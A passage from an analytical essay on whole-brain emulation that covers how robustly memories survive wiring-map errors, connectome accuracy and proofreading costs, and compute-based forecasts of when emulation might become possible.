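Fewer respondents (46%) agreed that someone could, even in theory, read a memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its biomolecules, and 32% disagreed. At least about a quarter of respondents must therefore have placed memories mainly in connections and their strengths without agreeing that a snapshot would be enough to read one. When the researchers asked what else might be necessary, 47% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences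 and mental states.

The researchers also asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. Respondents estimated the probability that a brain preserved this way under ideal conditions would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so quoting the median alone would make the field look more uncertain and less divided than it is.

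Most respondents thought that reading memories from a brain would require information about structures about 500 nanometres across, but not the atomic details of molecules. They disagreed about what was necessary between those scales, though a majority thought it would include the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which ordinary electron microscope images mostly don't show. If they are right, even a connectome with no tracing errors might be missing part of what an individual remembers.

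Asked directly about emulation, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories if the builders had a structural map of its brain and recordings from other members of its species. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%. Many respondents evidently doubt that recordings from other animals can fully replace recordings from the individual.

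Only 12% of the engram researchers and 7% of the COSYNE group replied, so the sample may not be representative. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for brain preservation replied at a higher rate. The engram researchers' median estimate for decoding a memory from a preserved brain was 30%, compared with 50% for the others, but so few of them replied that the difference could easily be due to chance. The published results also don't include an estimate of how many synapses could be wrong in a map before memories disappeared.

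### Deleting synapses from a memory network

Theory offers a way to estimate that number. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories in its synapses. Each of its N neurons is either on (+1) or off (−1) and connects to all the others. A memory is a pattern of ons and offs, written ξ. To store P patterns, the modeller sets the weight between neurons i and j to

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

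where μ runs over the patterns. Two neurons excite each other if they match in most patterns and inhibit each other if they mostly differ. Each neuron then switches on or off according to the sign of its total input. If the network starts with a damaged version of a stored pattern, it usually restores the rest, which is the model's version of recall.

Suppose someone deletes synapses at random, so that a fraction c survives. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, the surviving synapses push each neuron towards its correct state with a strength of c. The other patterns add noise with a standard deviation of about √(cP/N). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

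√(cN/P)

With 10,000 neurons and 500 patterns, the ratio is about 4.5. Deleting half the synapses reduces it to 3.2, and only about eight of the 10,000 neurons then receive an input with the wrong sign. The network can still recall its patterns because each memory is spread over all the synapses, so the losses largely average out.

If there are too many patterns, however, the wrong neurons mislead others until recall collapses. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that a large intact network can store about 0.138N patterns. In 1986 Sompolinsky extended the theory to diluted networks, which have lost synapses at random. Solving his equations for 10,000 neurons gives these capacities:

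| Synapses deleted | Patterns the network can still recall |
|---|---|
| None | 1,380 |
| 10% | 1,280 |
| 20% | 1,190 |
| 50% | 870 |
| 80% | 460 |

Capacity falls more slowly than the number of synapses, but the damage from deleting synapses depends on how full the network is. With 500 patterns stored, the network still works after losing half its synapses. With 1,300, it fails after losing 10%, even though it is then only 20 patterns over its new limit. Recall of all 1,300 fails together because the patterns share the same synapses.

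Nobody knows how close a human brain is to such a limit, or whether it has one of this kind. Hopfield's neurons also differ from real ones in ways that favour robustness, since each connects to every other and about half are active in every memory. The result covers only scattered omissions, not splits or merges.

### How exactly does a synapse store its strength?

A copy of a particular individual also needs the synapse strengths that learning has set. Electron microscope images can help to estimate these, because larger synapses tend to be stronger. Zeleznikow-Johnston's *The Memory Decoding Challenge* cites an experiment in which Holler and colleagues found a linear relationship between the size and strength of synapses in the neocortex.

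To estimate how precisely brains set these sizes, Bartol and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of synapses that should match. Most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus sit on spines, tiny protrusions from the dendrites. When one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, both receive nearly the same signals, so a precise learning process should make their spines the same size. The researchers found ten such pairs in a small block of rat hippocampus. Spine heads across the block varied about 60-fold in volume, but those within a pair typically differed by only around a tenth. Bartol and colleagues calculated that the synapses could have at least 26 distinguishable sizes, or about 4.7 bits per synapse.

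If memories use all 26 sizes, a scan that only separates large synapses from small ones would discard most of the stored information. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that when two cells in the mouse visual cortex shared two synapses, both tended to be large or both small, but the finer differences in size were unrelated. Those finer differences may be mostly random fluctuation, so a coarser scan might be enough, at least in that part of the cortex. The two studies examined different regions, and the ten pairs from the hippocampus are too few to settle what happens even there.

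Hopfield's network also works with coarse synaptic strengths. Sompolinsky calculated that if every weight keeps only its sign, so that all excitatory synapses are equally strong, as are all inhibitory ones, the capacity falls from 0.138N to about 0.10N. A network of 10,000 neurons could still recall about 1,020 patterns. Real synapses vary much more in strength than the weights in this network, so discarding their strengths would probably do more harm.

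### Memories outlast some of their synapses

Living brains replace synapses all the time. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) watched spines in the hippocampus of live mice and estimated that they last one to two weeks on average, which implies that almost all of them are replaced within about six weeks. A memory that stayed in this part of the hippocampus for longer than that would have to survive the loss of nearly every synapse that first held it. But a new memory seems to depend on a mouse's hippocampus for only about a month, so it may move to the cortex or fade before those synapses are gone.

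Cortical spines last longer. Yang, Pan and Gan (2009) found that learning a new skill made mice grow new spines in the cortex. Most of the new spines soon disappeared, but a small fraction lasted, potentially for life, as did most spines formed early in development.

In *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize* (2019), Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, describes two ways a memory could last under these conditions. Some large spines may stay in place for the rest of an animal's life. Alternatively, the network may refresh itself. When a few synapses vanish, the rest can still reactivate the whole pattern, and this activity strengthens replacements for the lost ones.

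An emulation with accurate learning rules might repair some scanning errors in the same way, but only if enough of the memory survived for the right pattern to reappear. If the damaged network settled into a wrong pattern, the same process would reinforce the mistake.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a more dramatic case, an experiment in which spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappeared when the neurons were cooled and reappeared in the same places when they were rewarmed. Surgeons sometimes cool patients deeply enough to stop their circulation and their brain's electrical activity, and long-term memories can survive this. A map of such a brain at its coldest might lack many spines even though the memories were intact. Whatever allows the spines to return must therefore hold some of the information.

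Memories can survive synapse turnover, but this is weak evidence about how many scanning errors they can survive. A living brain can compensate as it loses synapses, and it tends to lose small, weak spines first, whereas scanning errors may affect important synapses as often as others.

### When a few connections carry the memory

Some memories depend heavily on a small set of cells. Han and colleagues (2009) gave a small fraction of the cells in the mouse amygdala extra CREB, a protein that makes neurons more likely to become part of a memory. They trained the mice to fear a sound and then killed those cells. The mice no longer feared the sound, although they could learn the fear again. Killing a similar number of random cells did not remove the fear.

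Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) did something similar with synapses. They labelled spines in the motor cortex that had grown while mice learned to balance on a rotating rod and used light to shrink them. The mice lost much of the skill. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different task in the same region left the skill intact.

These experiments deliberately targeted the right cells and spines, which scanning errors would not do. Random errors could still be serious if each memory has few spare connections. Suppose a memory depends on ten connections, and the map misses each one with a probability of 5%. If recall needs all ten, the copy loses 40% of such memories. If any seven are enough, it loses about one in a thousand. Nobody has measured how many connections a real memory can spare. Spare connections also don't help if all ten sit on one branch, because a single split error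 can remove them together.

Sparse storage also makes memory loss harder to detect. An overfull Hopfield network loses all its memories at once, which any test of memory would reveal. A brain with sparse traces would lose some memories and keep others, so someone who asked it only a few questions about the past might easily miss the gaps.

If builders could recognise the connections that hold memories, they could check those more carefully. The evidence on how to recognise them is mixed. Zeleznikow-Johnston describes work on the amygdala by Choi and colleagues, in which neurons involved in the same fear memory formed stronger connections with each other than with unrelated neurons. But in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), Uytiepo and colleagues found that neurons active during learning had no strong preference for connecting to each other. These neurons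 had more of a kind of axon terminal that contacts several partners at once, whether or not those partners had also been active. The two regions may store memories differently, in which case builders couldn't use a single rule to find the important synapses everywhere.

### A prize for reading a memory

Hayworth runs a community called Aspirational Neuroscience, which offers $100,000 to the first group that decodes a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connectivity. Hayworth says that if the map alone is enough to decode a memory, large-scale electron microscopy could be a route to copying individuals, and if it isn't, researchers have a reason to develop scans that also label the molecules that matter for memory.

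"Non-trivial" excludes facts such as a history of exercise, which could be inferred from enlarged muscles. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston, working out a zebra finch's song or a rat's learned route through a maze from the animal's preserved brain would qualify. A complete emulation that reproduced an animal's learned behaviour would also qualify, but the organisers designed the challenge so that a group could win without one.

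Nobody had won the prize by December 2025, when Brain Inspired's podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025) presented a panel discussion about it, and the organisers do not appear to have announced a winner since. They also give smaller awards for research that makes progress towards the goal. INB's *Institute Research Recognized at Society for Neuroscience 2025* (2025) lists Sebastian Seung, Srinivas Turaga and Sven Dorkenwald as that year's recipients of these smaller awards.

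The five panellists guessed that someone would decode a "non-trivial" memory within two to five years, while the podcast's host guessed more than 30. Part of the gap arises because the panel could not agree on what "non-trivial" means. A panellist from Google wanted to count the bits of information a group recovers. One proposal was a simple maze in which a mouse learns to turn left or right, which would give one bit. Helene Schmidt, who studies the wiring of the hippocampus, suggested training ten or twenty mice on obstacle courses, each with a different order of obstacles. Five obstacles can be arranged in 120 orders, so reading one order correctly would recover about seven bits.

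The songbird is attractive because researchers already have a definite theory to test. In this theory, neurons in a region called HVC fire one after another like a clock, and each step triggers the commands for the next piece of song. If the theory is right, a map should contain a traceable chain of connections. For a mouse's route through a maze, Schmidt said researchers have many models but don't yet know exactly which connections to examine.

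A group that won the prize could also measure how much wiring error a real memory can tolerate. It could delete synapses from its map, or add realistic splits and merges, until it could no longer decode the memory. The result would probably overstate how much error an emulation can tolerate. The group can tell a left turn from a right one by pooling weak evidence from thousands of synapses and choosing the likelier answer, but an emulated mouse has to make the turn itself, using whatever connections the map contains.

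### Amnesia, and what people survive

Human memories could be damaged in the same way. Linssen and Koene note that manual proofreading suggests the fly larva's map is missing some real synapses. They argue that such omissions in the scan of a person could erase or distort memories, "presenting as retrograde amnesia" (the loss of memories from before an injury). They offer this only as a risk, because whether it would happen depends on how the errors are distributed and how robustly the brain stores information.

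The emulated person might not notice that a memory is missing. If they had no memory of a holiday, they would have no reason to suspect that it happened, and a relative who asked about it might put the gap down to ordinary forgetting. A distorted memory could be even harder to detect, because the emulation would describe it confidently.

One reply is that people survive much greater damage to their brains. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison lost memories of the years before the operation and could form almost no new ones of facts or events, yet he kept his language, his early memories and much of his personality. Few people would say that the operation killed him. On most views, strokes, ageing and ordinary forgetting also change the brain without replacing the person.

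The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a rough threshold in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. These connections are made up of direct links such as memories, intentions and character traits. He counted a connection from one day to the next as strong if it included at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from day to day. By that standard, a copy could lose many links and still count as a continuation of the original. But nobody knows how many wrong synapses it would take to break half of a person's psychological links.

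The comparison with patients may also be too favourable to emulation. Molaison kept the same body and most of the same living brain, so his identity did not depend on how much he remembered. A copy is linked to the original only by resemblance, and each lost memory weakens that link. People who think only psychological continuity matters will reject this distinction, but even they can agree that surviving an operation is a lower standard than surviving it unharmed. A project that promised to preserve someone's memories would fail if it produced a recognisable person with severe amnesia.

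Scanning errors would also occur throughout the brain, whereas surgery or a stroke destroys one area and leaves the wiring elsewhere as it was. If memories are widely distributed, scattered errors may do less harm than a lesion that removes the same number of synapses. But they could slightly alter moods, habits and skills that Molaison's operation did not affect.

Even a perfect copy might change once it is running. Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body could shift a person's needs, goals and personality, and they suggest doing the first tests immediately after the emulation starts. It would be harder to separate the effects of wiring errors from those of the person's new circumstances in later tests.

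## How accurate are today's wiring maps, and what should a project pay for?

Researchers have measured the accuracy of several wiring maps. Their figures show where errors enter, how long people spend correcting them, and which errors nobody can correct once the brain is gone.

### Errors from staining and cutting

Some errors arise from preparing the tissue, before imaging begins. An electron microscope shows cell membranes clearly only if they have been stained with a heavy metal, and *The mind of a mouse* lists evenly staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue among the hurdles to mapping a whole mouse brain. Dissection can also damage cells, which may be why some neurons in the images behind the FlyWire map look unusually dark. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* reports that the software traced these neurons less well.

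Cutting can lose tissue. The MICrONS team cut its cubic millimetre of mouse cortex into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts for 12 days, ready to stop it if several sections in a row were at risk. The team lost about 0.1% of the sections in the part it reconstructed, and never two in a row, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. It still had to reconstruct the block as two separate pieces, because it had re-trimmed the block and changed the knife partway through.

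A mouse brain a centimetre long would yield 250,000 such sections, and the project would lose 250 of them at the same rate. If the losses were independent, the chance of losing at least two adjacent sections would be about 22%. A damaged knife tends to spoil several sections in a row, so the real risk is probably higher.

Sections can also fold or shift. Large folds were the main cause of reconstruction errors in MICrONS. Software could straighten the image around a fold but could not recover what was hidden inside it. In the fly images, missing sections left branches unfinished, and shifted sections led the software to join branches that don't belong together.

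### Errors from tracing

Tracing software handles dendrites much better than axons, which are often thinner. In MICrONS, 99% of the input synapses the software assigned to a cell were correct before proofreading. Axons needed far more work, because Ding and colleagues had to extend them as well as remove false merges, whereas the dendrites mostly needed only the removal of merges. The software had also fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 clumps, equivalent to about a fifth of the neurons the team eventually separated.

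A map of part of a songbird's brain shows a similar pattern. An expert checked 500 neurons of one type and found false merges in only six, but *The songbird basal ganglia connectome* reports broken axons in every class of neuron that sends its axon out of its own region.

Breaks affect long axons most because they accumulate along the length. If the software makes one break per millimetre on average, at random, the probability that a point on the axon is still connected to its cell body is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them along the axon in millimetres. That is 37% at one millimetre and less than 1% at five. The longest excitatory axon the MICrONS team reconstructed has 18.9 millimetres of branches, so it would have about 19 breaks. The same error rate therefore damages a map of a mouse brain much more than a map of a fly brain, because mouse axons are longer.

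### Errors in the synapses

Researchers measure synapse detection by precision, the share of the map's synapses that are real, and recall, the share of real synapses that the map contains. The MICrONS team compared the software's results with 8,611 synapses marked by people and estimated a precision of 96% and a recall of 89%. In a separate test on 191 synapses, the software identified the correct pair of cells 98% of the time.

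*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* reports a median precision of 88% for the fly hemibrain, counting a connection as correct only if the synapse and both its partners were right. Precision was at least 70% for nine out of ten cell types.

A correctly detected synapse is of little use if one side belongs to a loose fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that software detected about 130 million synapses in the FlyWire brain, but the finished wiring diagram includes only about 50 million of them. Some of the rest are presumably false detections, and many involve loose fragments. *A comprehensive neuroanatomical survey of the Drosophila Lobula Plate Tangential Neurons* describes months of extra proofreading on 58 visual neurons in the hemibrain. For the most important ones, the goal was to follow only 40%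 of their output synapses to a traced partner. If that required joining more than 1,000 loose fragments, the proofreaders settled for 30%.

MICrONS does better on this measure. Once someone has proofread a cell's axon, the map links 60–95% of its detected output synapses to a cell with a known cell body. One such neuron has 1,412 output synapses, of which 359 end on fragments. The software finds only 89% of synapses, so the map links roughly 53–85% of a proofread cell's real output synapses to identified partners. A whole-brain map should improve on this, because some of the missing cell bodies lie outside the block.

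Error rates also differ between types of synapse. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* reports that precision and recall for inhibitory synapses, or for synapses on dendritic shafts, are 78–97% of the values for excitatory synapses, or for synapses on spines. If the low end applied to recall in MICrONS, the software would find 89% of the excitatory synapses but only 69% of the inhibitory ones. This would change the balance between excitation and inhibition, which a uniform loss would not do.

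The map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex is much further from finished than the fly's. Proofreaders have corrected only a small part of it, so nobody can yet give a comparable figure for its overall accuracy.

### How long proofreading takes

The table divides the reported effort by the number of neurons, assuming that people work 2,000 hours a year.

| Map or estimate | Effort | Time per neuron |
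|---|---|---|
| Fly hemibrain | over 50 person-years, about 25,000 neurons | about 4 hours |
| FlyWire | 33 person-years, 139,255 neurons | 28 minutes |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 44 person-years, about 167,000 neurons | 32 minutes |
| MICrONS, axons only | 100–1,000 edits at 400–600 a week | 7–100 hours |
| Whole mouse brain, estimated | 100,000 person-years, 70 million neurons | about 3 hours |

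*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives the neuron count for FlyWire. The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* gives the effort for the male fly, which 29 proofreaders worked on over three years. The comparison is rough because the projects stopped at different levels of completeness and used different software.

The estimate for a whole mouse brain comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British health-research charity Wellcome. That estimate looks low beside the MICrONS figures. Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) says one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, the whole brain would need 1.4 million person-years. Wellcome's average may still be reasonable if most neurons are simpler than the cortical cells researchers have chosen to trace. For example, inhibitory neurons in MICrONS started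 out more complete than excitatory ones.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

According to Schons, Wellcome's report estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce roughly 500 petabytes of images, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, cites the same report's estimate that aligning the images and tracing the neurons automatically would cost $400 million a year for two years.

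E11 Bio also says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total. By these figures, the share is between 86% and 95%, so automating proofreading would make the project much cheaper but still leave about $1.1 billion of other costs.

Even the proofreading estimate may be too low. It is $100–300 per neuron, whereas Schons puts the current price for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the full cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, whose neurons are much smaller than a mouse's.

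### Correcting only some of the errors

Suppose proofreaders could finish a mouse neuron in 19 minutes, a little faster than FlyWire's average for a fly neuron. Seventy million neurons would then take about 22 million hours, or 11,000 person-years. Wellcome's figures imply that proofreading costs $35–105 an hour, so the total cost would be $0.8–2.3 billion.

A project could spend less by correcting only merges. Extending axons takes the most time in MICrONS, so this estimate assumes that 15 of the 19 minutes go to splits and four to merges. The work would then fall to 4.7 million hours. The resulting map would have few false partners, but it could not support a whole-brain emulation, because most long axons would be in pieces and distant regions would be largely disconnected.

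A project could also correct merges everywhere but repair splits only where they affect strong connections. A proofreader could then ignore small twigs with one or two synapses. Suppose this cuts the time spent on splits by 80%. *Autoproof* (2025) reports a saving of that size on a related problem in the male fly. Software ranked the proposed joins, which let people make 90% of them with 20% of the effort.

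| Errors corrected | Minutes per neuron | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 22.2 million | $0.8–2.3 billion |
| Merges only | 4 | 4.7 million | $160–490 million |
| Merges, and splits in strong connections | 7 | 8.2 million | $290–860 million |

The last option is the most sensible of the cheaper ones, because a strong connection can lose a twig and survive. The same reasoning applies to missed synapses. If the software has an independent 89% chance of finding each synapse, it misses a one-synapse connection one time in nine but a four-synapse connection only once in about 7,000. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* used a similar calculation for excitatory connections in the cortex, which have 4.3 synapses on average. It predicted that its software would find 97.1% of these connections, and that 98.5% of the connections it found would be real.

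False synapses mostly create single-synapse connections, so researchers often delete the weakest connections from a map. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* describes this as common practice in fly research. This filtering costs almost nothing, but it also deletes real connections, and the right threshold depends on the animal. The ten-synapse threshold from the fly would delete nearly all local excitatory connections in the cortex.

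Proofreaders also need to know when to stop. *Autoproof* joined 200,000 fragments automatically, but this raised the completeness of the male fly's connections by only 1.3 percentage points. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) found that simple measures of the whole network level off predictably as people correct it, so a team can estimate how much more a measure will change even if it has no perfect map for comparison.

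That is useful for studying the network's overall structure, but it is a poor stopping rule for an emulation. The three interneurons that the simulated walking circuit needed would hardly affect a statistic averaged over a whole nervous system. A safer plan is to proofread everything roughly, run the model, and spend the remaining hours on the circuits where it fails.

Ding and colleagues chose what to proofread based on their scientific question. They fully proofread 84 neurons and, for another 64, extended only the branches that ran back to the primary visual cortex. An emulation project has less freedom to be selective because it eventually needs the whole brain.

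### Is $100 million realistic?

Schons argues that three advances have opened a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Later in the essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost low hundreds of millions of dollars and each further one tens of millions, assuming software does nearly all the proofreading. These figures are projections, since nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain at this resolution.

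One advance is PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google released in 2025. Google trained it on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognize plausible shapes, and it rejects joins that would produce implausible ones. Its developers tested it on all the axons in an electron-microscope volume of mouse cortex and measured about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software made. They also report that people can proofread up to 84 times as much tissue per hour with it, but this figure is less reliable because it is a best case and its baseline is an earlier estimate for a whole mouse brain.

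Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion by 84 gives $83–250 million, so proofreading alone could use up the $100 million. The estimate is even higher if the speed Schons reports, 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, refers to an hour of a person's work. Half a cubic centimetre of mouse brain would then take about 7.4 million hours and cost $260–780 million.

Another advance is expansion microscopy. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water, which pulls the tissue's parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used it in a method called LICONN. Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and can show labelled molecules. But tracing still means following each neuron from one image to the next, so a lost section does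 the same kind of damage as before.

E11 Bio's protein barcodes address that weakness. Viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into a living animal's brain. Each neuron takes up a random combination, which serves as its barcode. If two fragments on either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same cell.

Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, tested this in about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. They report that software could trace a barcoded neuron eight times as far before making an error as it could with a single-colour label. That comparison is with another kind of light microscopy, not with the electron microscopy in Wellcome's estimate. The saving in labour was smaller than eightfold, as the number of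 corrections needed fell from 1,466 to 690 when the software used barcodes as well as shape.

The software then used the barcodes to rejoin broken pieces. On one standard measure, this reduced split errors from 0.144 to 0.057 but raised merge errors from 0.010 to 0.029. Whether the result is better for emulation depends on how much more harm a merge does than a split.

Only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the sample had a barcode, and 80% of those barcodes were unique. If every neuron had an independent 49% chance of getting a barcode, both neurons would have one in only 24% of connections. Eighteen proteins allow at most 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations, far fewer than a mouse's 70 million neurons. Repeats matter less if the cells that share a barcode are far apart, but a long axon passes many other cells.

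The images may also be too coarse for the finest axons. Park and colleagues expanded the tissue fivefold, so each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) covered 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres of the original brain. The thinnest axons are 50 nanometres or less across. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the required resolution at a few tens of nanometres. Schons notes that newer methods can expand tissue twentyfold. Synapse detection scored 0.95 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but matching synapses to the right neurons scored only 0.85.

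A project can't simply multiply these gains, because Google tested PATHFINDER on electron-microscope images, while E11 Bio tested its barcodes on light-microscope images of expanded tissue. Barcodes also have to enter the brain while the animal is alive, which makes them hard to use in a person and useless for a brain that is already preserved.

Independent evidence indicates that software can take over much of the proofreading. The MICrONS team made more than 164,000 edits with an automated system described in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025). In *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues trained a single model on more than 700,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps. It matched human accuracy at correcting splits and recognising merges. But repairing a merge is harder than recognising one, because it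 also requires finding the right place to cut.

These results make it plausible for the cost of a mouse connectome to fall from the billions of dollars Wellcome estimated to hundreds of millions. Reaching $100 million would also require imaging and automated tracing, which Wellcome put at about $1.1 billion, to become more than ten times cheaper. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, which is his mouse figure multiplied by 1,000.

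### What a project can put off

Tracing and proofreading can wait, because a project can reprocess stored images whenever the software improves. The FlyWire researchers, for example, realigned images that another team had taken and released to the public, traced them with newer software and produced the first map of a whole adult fly brain.

Keeping the raw images is therefore the easiest policy to recommend. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, petabytes of data are expensive to store and back up, and hard to share. But if archival storage costs $12 per terabyte per year, one copy of a 500-petabyte mouse scan would cost $6 million a year, or 2–3% of Wellcome's estimate for the imaging.

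Stored images contain only what the microscope captured. Electron microscopy misses most molecular markers, and the scan uses up the brain, so a project can't go back for those markers or for higher resolution. With expansion microscopy, a project can go back for a marker it missed, as long as the expanded tissue survives. Park and colleagues washed out their stains and applied new ones eight times, and still detected 23 different proteins.

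It can't do so indefinitely. Imaging those 23 proteins took 12 rounds. Schons thinks an accurate model may need hundreds of molecular labels, and 200 labels at the same pace would take more than 100 rounds.

Scanning more finely as a precaution is expensive. Halving the voxel width in all three dimensions multiplies the number of voxels by eight. If costs rise in proportion, imaging a mouse brain would cost $1.6–2.4 billion instead of $200–300 million, and finishing in five years would take 160 microscopes.

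Builders can find out whether they need higher resolution by scanning a small block very finely, blurring the images step by step and noting when the tracing begins to fail. The MICrONS team imaged its block at 4 nanometres but did most of its work at 8 to save space.

A project can record activity only while the animal is alive, so recordings have the earliest deadline. They are also hard to match to the map. The MICrONS team recorded about 75,900 neurons, but experts had matched only 15,439 cells in the map to recordings by hand. Automatic methods matched about twice as many, and agreed with the experts on 83–84% of the cells that both had matched. Matching a recording to the wrong cell adds an error that better tracing would not remove.

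### Buying too much or too little

Whether to pay for extra data depends on how likely the project is to need it and on whether it could scan another brain. Suppose a mouse scan costs $300 million and a set of molecular markers adds $60 million. If the builders leave the markers out and later need them, they must scan a second mouse with the markers for $360 million. Including the markers at the start is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them is more than one in six.

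At a probability of exactly one in six, both choices have an expected cost of $60 million. A $10 million pilot study that settled the question would reduce the expected cost to $20 million, made up of $10 million for the pilot and a one-in-six chance of paying $60 million for the markers.

This is the best argument for starting with small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and using the data to find out which details an emulation needs. Schons estimates that an industrial process for doing this with several insect or fish brains would cost about $100 million. The first such data set from a larval zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and he expects later ones to be much cheaper.

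A pilot in a fly would leave some questions about a mouse unanswered. Fly brain tissue has about 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre, compared with fewer than one in mammalian cortex, and its neurons are finer, so a fly may need higher resolution than a mouse. But fly axons are short, so a fly pilot would make tracing errors look less serious than they are in a mammal. The mouse work that Wellcome recommends would help to fill this gap. It includes a whole mouse connectome within 10–15 years and maps of many smaller pieces of mouse brain that also have activity recordings or molecular labels.

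It is therefore reasonable to test whole worms, fish and flies first, then pieces of mouse brain, and then a whole mouse, keeping the raw images throughout. At each stage, the builders should collect more data than they expect to need, so that they can remove measurements one at a time and learn which ones matter. Later, larger scans can leave out the measurements that made no difference.

A project that wants to copy a particular person has only one brain to scan, so almost any affordable measurement would be worth including. Chemical preservation may allow the scan to wait for years, until tests on animals have shown which resolution and markers it needs. But recordings of the person's brain activity must be made while the person is alive, so the builders would have to choose which ones to make when they have the least evidence about what they will need.

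## How does uncertainty about the required fidelity change forecasts?

Every forecast of when someone will emulate a human brain includes a guess about how closely the model must match the brain. Forecasters have mostly focused on the level of detail, from point neurons down to molecules, because it determines how much computing an emulation needs. They have paid much less attention to how many mistakes the model can contain.

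### The roadmap's dates

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power that a human emulation would need for most of their eleven levels of detail. They multiplied the number of items the computer has to track by the operations needed to update each one and by the updates per second. At level 5, electrophysiology, they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, about 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10²² operations per second.

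They turned these demands into dates by extending past trends in computing prices. Computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The table gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to run an emulation in real time.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
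|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Going from level 4 to level 6 raises the computing demand ten-million-fold and delays the forecast date by 25 years on the faster computing trend and 45 years on the slower one. The choice of trend matters about as much, moving the date for level 5 by 35 years. A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower.

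The roadmap's figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second for level 4 looks wrong. It lists 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. Correcting this would push the dates for level 4 back by about four to six years.

The first date on the faster trend, 2019, has passed, but computing is still too expensive. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, an H100 chip can perform about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain simulation needs, and rents for about $2 an hour. Reaching 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about 15,000 chips and cost about $30,000 an hour, so $1 million would last about 33 hours.

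### Sandberg's model

The roadmap's dates cover only computing, but an emulation also needs a scan and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combines all three. Its Monte Carlo model draws random values for the unknown quantities, calculates the result and repeats the process to generate 100,000 scenarios.

For each scenario, Sandberg draws a level of detail at random from a bell curve centred near detailed electrophysiology. About two-thirds of the draws fall within one level of the centre. The level determines the computing demand, much as in the roadmap. Sandberg then draws a future trend in computing prices and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. The hardware is ready when the budget can first buy enough computing power.

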